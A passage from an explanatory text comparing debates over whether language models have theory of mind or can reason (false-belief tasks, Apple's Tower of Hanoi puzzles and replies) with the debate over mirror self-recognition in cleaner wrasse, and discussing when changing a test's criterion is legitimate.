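Psychologists test children's theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In the best-known one, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Children begin to answer "on the table" at around four, when they understand that Sally doesn't know about the move. In another version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The child has to say what Sam thinks is in it.

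Michal Kosinski (2024) tried both kinds of task on 11 language models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts Kosinski's view that either the tests are valid and language models have a theory of mind, or the models lack one and psychologists must reconsider the tests.

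The dilemma can be avoided if the tests lack measurement invariance between children and models, meaning that they don't measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. That may be the case, but anyone who makes this argument has to provide evidence for it.

Tomer Ullman (2023) tried to show this by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 had answered the original correctly, but it still said that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that whatever was inside these models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind". He used the same criterion as Kosinski but added the prediction that anyone who keeps track of what Sam knows should notice that she can see into the bag. Pfungst had tested Hans in much the same way, by putting blinders on him.

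Strachan and colleagues (2024) then compared GPT-4 with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, and better on irony. Critics objected that GPT-4's training data probably included the published tests. Another group wrote new tests and found that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

Strachan and colleagues also gave people altered stories like Ullman's. People did worse on these than on the originals, though still better than the models. Ullman's argument had assumed that people would find the changes trivial, which turned out to be partly wrong.

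Pi and colleagues (2025) looked at why models fail the altered stories. Many of the errors came from models not working out that a person can see through a transparent bag, and many disappeared when the researchers spelled this out. A child who didn't know the word "transparent" would fail the story too, and nobody would conclude that she had no idea what other people believe.

### Matching answers or matching computations

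Ullman was also one of the authors of the most useful diagnosis of the dispute. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree largely because they mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. Suppose that people see an action *A* and infer a mental state *M*, and that a model given the same action infers *M*′. Some researchers ask only whether the two answers match:

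*M* = *M*′

Others want to know about the process. If people get from the action to the mental state by a computation *f*, so that *f*(*A*) = *M*, and the model uses a computation *f*′, they ask whether

*f* = *f*′

According to Hu and colleagues, most of the evidence in favour of language models concerns their answers, while most of the researchers who produced evidence against them were trying to find out how the models compute those answers. Both sides could be right, because a model can give the same answers as people but compute them differently.

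Part of the dispute is therefore verbal, and that part should go away once researchers state which question they are asking. Hu and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluations test for the computation. But psychologists don't agree on what that computation, *f*, is. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. They may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a judgement. Until psychologists know which of these methods people use, nobody can say whether a model does the same, so Green's problem arises even in a field with many tests.

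Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers could make progress by testing whether a principle carries over to new situations. A researcher might train a system on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then show it a character who can either go through a hole in a barrier or walk round the barrier. The system should be able to predict that the character will go through the hole if it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, but not if it has only learned about bridges.

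They also warn about "training away" failures. If a company adds each published failure to a model's training data, the model will stop failing those items without necessarily getting better at anything else. So when a model stops making a famous mistake, that is weak evidence of progress unless researchers also test it on new items.

### Newer models and harder tests

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories using Ullman's principles, because newer models might have seen his. They tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. These models were almost perfect on the Sally and Anne stories. On the altered stories they were right most of the time, but they nearly always failed two of the seven types.

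In one of the stories the models failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and goes out, and then Adu comes back. All the models answered that Adu would look on the chest. This seems to be wrong because the flower is now on top of the suitcase, where Adu would see it as soon as he came in. Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task".

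De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard for models because the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The models may instead have recognised a familiar kind of story and given the familiar answer. The researchers could check by adding a sentence saying that Adu can see the flower, as Pi and colleagues did with the bag. If the models still failed, that would count against De Haan and colleagues' explanation.

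Switching Claude's reasoning off lowered its score on the altered stories from 10 to 7 out of 14. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it himself. Claude said he would believe the label, but when the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and gave a good explanation. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, which is a claim about performance more than competence. They say they treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it. But they take Ullman's criticism seriously, because the weakness he described shows up in what models say.

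Other researchers have replaced stories with tasks in which the model has to act. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play two games against computer opponents. In one, the player is an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The program adapts to the player, so anticipating its choices helps. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. A simple opponent might switch to paper after you repeatedly play rock, while a more sophisticated one also allows for you anticipating that switch. GPT-5 adjusted to the different opponents better than people did.

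The same study shows why a good result can mislead. Some models earned far more when the researchers had them predict the opponent's move before each round. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so the gain did not come from a better understanding of its opponent.

Sohail and colleagues therefore also compared each player's choices with several mathematical models of decision-making. In one, the player learns only from their winnings. In another, the player predicts the opponent from past moves, and in a third, the player also considers how their own moves will influence the opponent. The third fitted people best, and the researchers report signs of such reasoning in language models too, though these signs varied widely between language models. This method provides more evidence about the underlying computation than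 a score does, but it still relies on choices alone.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55%, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 36%, while two older, smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. A yes-or-no answer about whether models can do this would hide these differences.

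Some models may overestimate how well people do on theory-of-mind tests because they rely on published results. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that asked models to predict how people would do on a false-belief story about a violin. Between 59% and 71% of people chose the container where the violin's owner had left it. GPT-5 predicted 80–85%, and roughly half of its reasoning traces mentioned research findings, with remarks such as "studies show 80–90%".

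Small models can be much better at identifying what characters believe than at using those beliefs to predict what they will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% for identifying what characters knew but only 28.9% for predicting their behaviour, with two answers to choose from. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the second score to 63.2%. The paper does not conclude that the model already had the ability, since the reminder may have supplied part of what it lacked.

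All of these studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. Still, both sides have changed their predictions. Neither side now expects a leading model to fail the standard Sally and Anne story, and enthusiasts have come to expect strange failures on slightly different versions of it. The question about computation has become a separate subject. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers theory of mind in both a chapter on behaviour and a chapter on cognition.

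### Apple's puzzles

The dispute about reasoning moved faster. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that language models can't reason. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because the questions may have been in the models' training data. Models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people had found the 2025 one easier.

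The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. The most famous is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. She can move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes

2ⁿ − 1

moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

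On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds solved almost none. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, reasoning models began to write less working, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop a general ability to solve problems like these.

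### Reasoning or typing

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. His most damaging point was about River Crossing. The researchers had used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with that boat, but the researchers had still marked models wrong for not solving them.

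Lawsen also argued that models had hit limits on answer length. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces one at a time. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can therefore write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 15, which needs about 330,000. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admitted that he ran too few trials to be sure.

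Output limits can't explain the failures with eight disks, since 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks the first mistake usually came at around move 40. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not wrong moves.

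Whether such mistakes amount to a collapse of reasoning is less clear. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It will finish the 31 moves for five disks on 73% of its attempts and the 255 moves for eight disks on about 8%, because

0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73 and 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08

The model's score would fall sharply even though only the length of the task had changed. This can't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Still, a sudden drop in the number of perfect solutions doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached the limit of its reasoning.

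The revised paper also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues maintained that their conclusion still held, because most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time to remove the problem of length. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, which counts against Lawsen. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

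The River Crossing results count against Apple. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with the two-seat boat that Apple had used for three pairs. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and three seats, and very few sequences of moves solve them. So the number of pairs, Apple's measure of difficulty, was a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was for the model.

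Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out letting models write programs because, they argued, someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. They cited the Chinese Room and compared a model with a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. Lawsen thinks the real question is whether tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing". A student who can state the general method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks arguably understands the puzzle better than one who can only move the disks. But a model may have copied the program from its training data, where solutions to the puzzle are common. A fairer test would use a newly invented puzzle and ask for both the method and the moves.

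The two sides now agree that models can produce the method and still make mistakes when they carry out a few hundred steps by hand. They disagree about whether to call that a failure of reasoning. Most people would lose their place in 255 moves without pegs to look at, and Apple compared models only with other models on these puzzles, not with people. If the two sides stopped using the word "reasoning", they could still disagree about how far newer models will get, but that is easy to test.

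Newer models seem able to keep going for longer. METR has reportedly seen them finish week-long tasks, though with tools, which Apple excluded. Models released in 2026 still fail unexpectedly. *BrainBench* (2026) sets trick questions that depend on common sense. On questions that hide a physical constraint, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 73% right. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 got only 47% with reasoning switched on, while GPT-4o Mini, a much older and smaller model, got 73%.

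### Fish in the mirror

Researchers who study animals have had a similar argument. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, then put red dye on their faces while they were under anaesthetic. They touched the marks much more often with the mirror than they had without it. Gallup concluded that they recognised themselves, and many scientists have treated passing this test as evidence of self-awareness. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* lists dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows among the other animals with this ability, though cautious scientists accept the evidence only for great apes.

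Masanori Kohda and his colleagues tried the mirror test on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, they explain that the wrasse is a good candidate because it notices small spots and has a reason to care about them. It naturally bites parasites it sees on other fish, so a wrasse that took its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror and fail the test.

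*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports a mirror test on fish. After each fish had spent about a week with a mirror, the researchers put a brown mark under the skin of its throat at night. The next morning they filmed it for two hours with the mirror covered and two hours with it uncovered. A fish can't touch its own throat, so they counted how often it scraped its throat on a rock or the bottom of the tank. If the mark merely itched, the fish should have scraped at it in both periods.

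The primatologist Frans de Waal was unconvinced by the first study, which involved only a few fish. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, he pointed out that the fish had done strange things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, but that nobody could tell whether they were exploring their reflections, and it was hard to know whether they were looking at the mark. He thought it took a generous interpretation to count scraping as self-inspection.

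Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) responded in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* by testing more fish and varying the colour of the mark and the fish's experience with mirrors. All 14 new fish with a brown mark scraped their throats, but only when a mirror was present. Including the first study, 17 of 18 fish (94%) had passed, the highest rate for any species tested in large numbers.

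The team then tested the fish with photographs, which the original test doesn't include. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves as readily as photographs of strangers. After they had lived with a mirror and passed the mark test, they still attacked the strangers but were much less aggressive towards their own photographs. Experiments with composite photographs led the researchers to conclude that a wrasse recognises its own face.

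Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show how a system can pass a test for an uninteresting reason. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success wouldn't show that the test is useless for children. The wrasse's responses to photographs are hard to explain in this way, because a simple rule about brown spots doesn't predict that a fish will stop attacking one particular face.

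Some people would still rather reject the mirror test than accept that a fish is self-aware. They face much the same dilemma that Kosinski posed about language models. De Waal proposed a gradualist view as a way out, in which self-awareness comes in degrees and many species fall somewhere between having no sense of themselves and recognising themselves as apes do.

This proposal changes the question from whether the wrasse is self-aware to how its abilities compare with those of other animals. Researchers can investigate that by testing, for instance, whether a species uses mirrors to inspect parts of its body it can't normally see. But the proposal is useful only if someone defines the degrees. If recognising one's face, keeping track of one's body and thinking about one's future are separate abilities, an animal could have a lot of one and none of another, and no single scale would fit.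 Whether they are separate is a disagreement about what self-awareness is, so counting more throat scrapes won't resolve it.

### Three disputes compared

| Dispute | What testing settled | What it left | Kind of disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind in language models | Leading models of 2025 pass standard false-belief stories and many altered ones, but fail some in which the character can see what has happened | Whether they infer beliefs as people do, and whether they have to | Factual about the models' mechanisms, verbal about "has", ontological about what people do |
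| Reasoning in language models | Some of Apple's puzzles were impossible, and output limits don't explain the early mistakes | Whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without tools or mistakes | Mostly verbal, with a factual part about newer models |
| Self-recognition in the cleaner wrasse | The fish respond to marks they can see only in a mirror, and treat their own photographs differently | Whether this requires self-awareness, and whether self-awareness is one thing | Mostly ontological |

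### Refining a criterion and moving the goalposts

People often ask for a harder test when a result contradicts their view, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the request is reasonable. Researchers removed the giveaway words from the argument test after BERT had passed it, but they could show that BERT had been relying on those words instead of the argument.

A critic can legitimately change a criterion after a test is passed if she can explain how something could pass the old test without the ability, and can say what result would satisfy her now. Her explanation shouldn't depend on who passed. She also has to apply the new criterion to all subjects, as Strachan and colleagues did when they gave the altered stories to people. If she says that scraping a mark isn't enough for a fish to pass the mirror test, she should be able to explain why touching one is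 enough for a chimpanzee.

A surprising pass can itself be a reason to doubt a test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that wrasses are self-aware, that a self-aware wrasse would certainly pass, and that one without self-awareness would have a 10% chance of passing in some other way. After a pass, the probability that wrasses are self-aware should be

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

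She should be nine times as confident as before, though she can still reasonably think it unlikely. But she has now admitted that animals can pass without self-awareness, so unless she can explain why this applies only to fish, she should also be less confident about magpies and elephants. If she keeps her old opinion about them and rejects the test only for the wrasse, she is changing the standard after seeing the result.

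Defenders of a system can do the same thing in reverse by finding an excuse for every failure. The remedy is to test each excuse. Pi and colleagues suspected that models had trouble with what transparency implies, not with reasoning about belief, and many of the errors went away when they explained the transparency. The excuse that River Crossing was unfair also held up, but the one that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long mostly didn't. De Haan and colleagues' suggestion that models fail because they can't picture the room hasn't been tested yet.

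The demand that a model use the same computation as people is harder to classify. There is a good reason for it, since a lookup table could match people's answers, and Ullman and his co-authors make it openly. But as long as nobody knows what people's computation is, no test result can prove a critic who makes this demand wrong. She can make the demand testable by naming one feature she thinks the computation must have, such as carrying over from bridges to barriers, and accepting the result of a test for that feature.

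Jonas could do this with his claim that the model doesn't understand arguments. He can't foresee every shortcut a model might find, so it would be foolish to promise never to revise his test. But before the next test, he can write down what he would count as a shortcut, how he would check for it, and what he'll say if he finds none.
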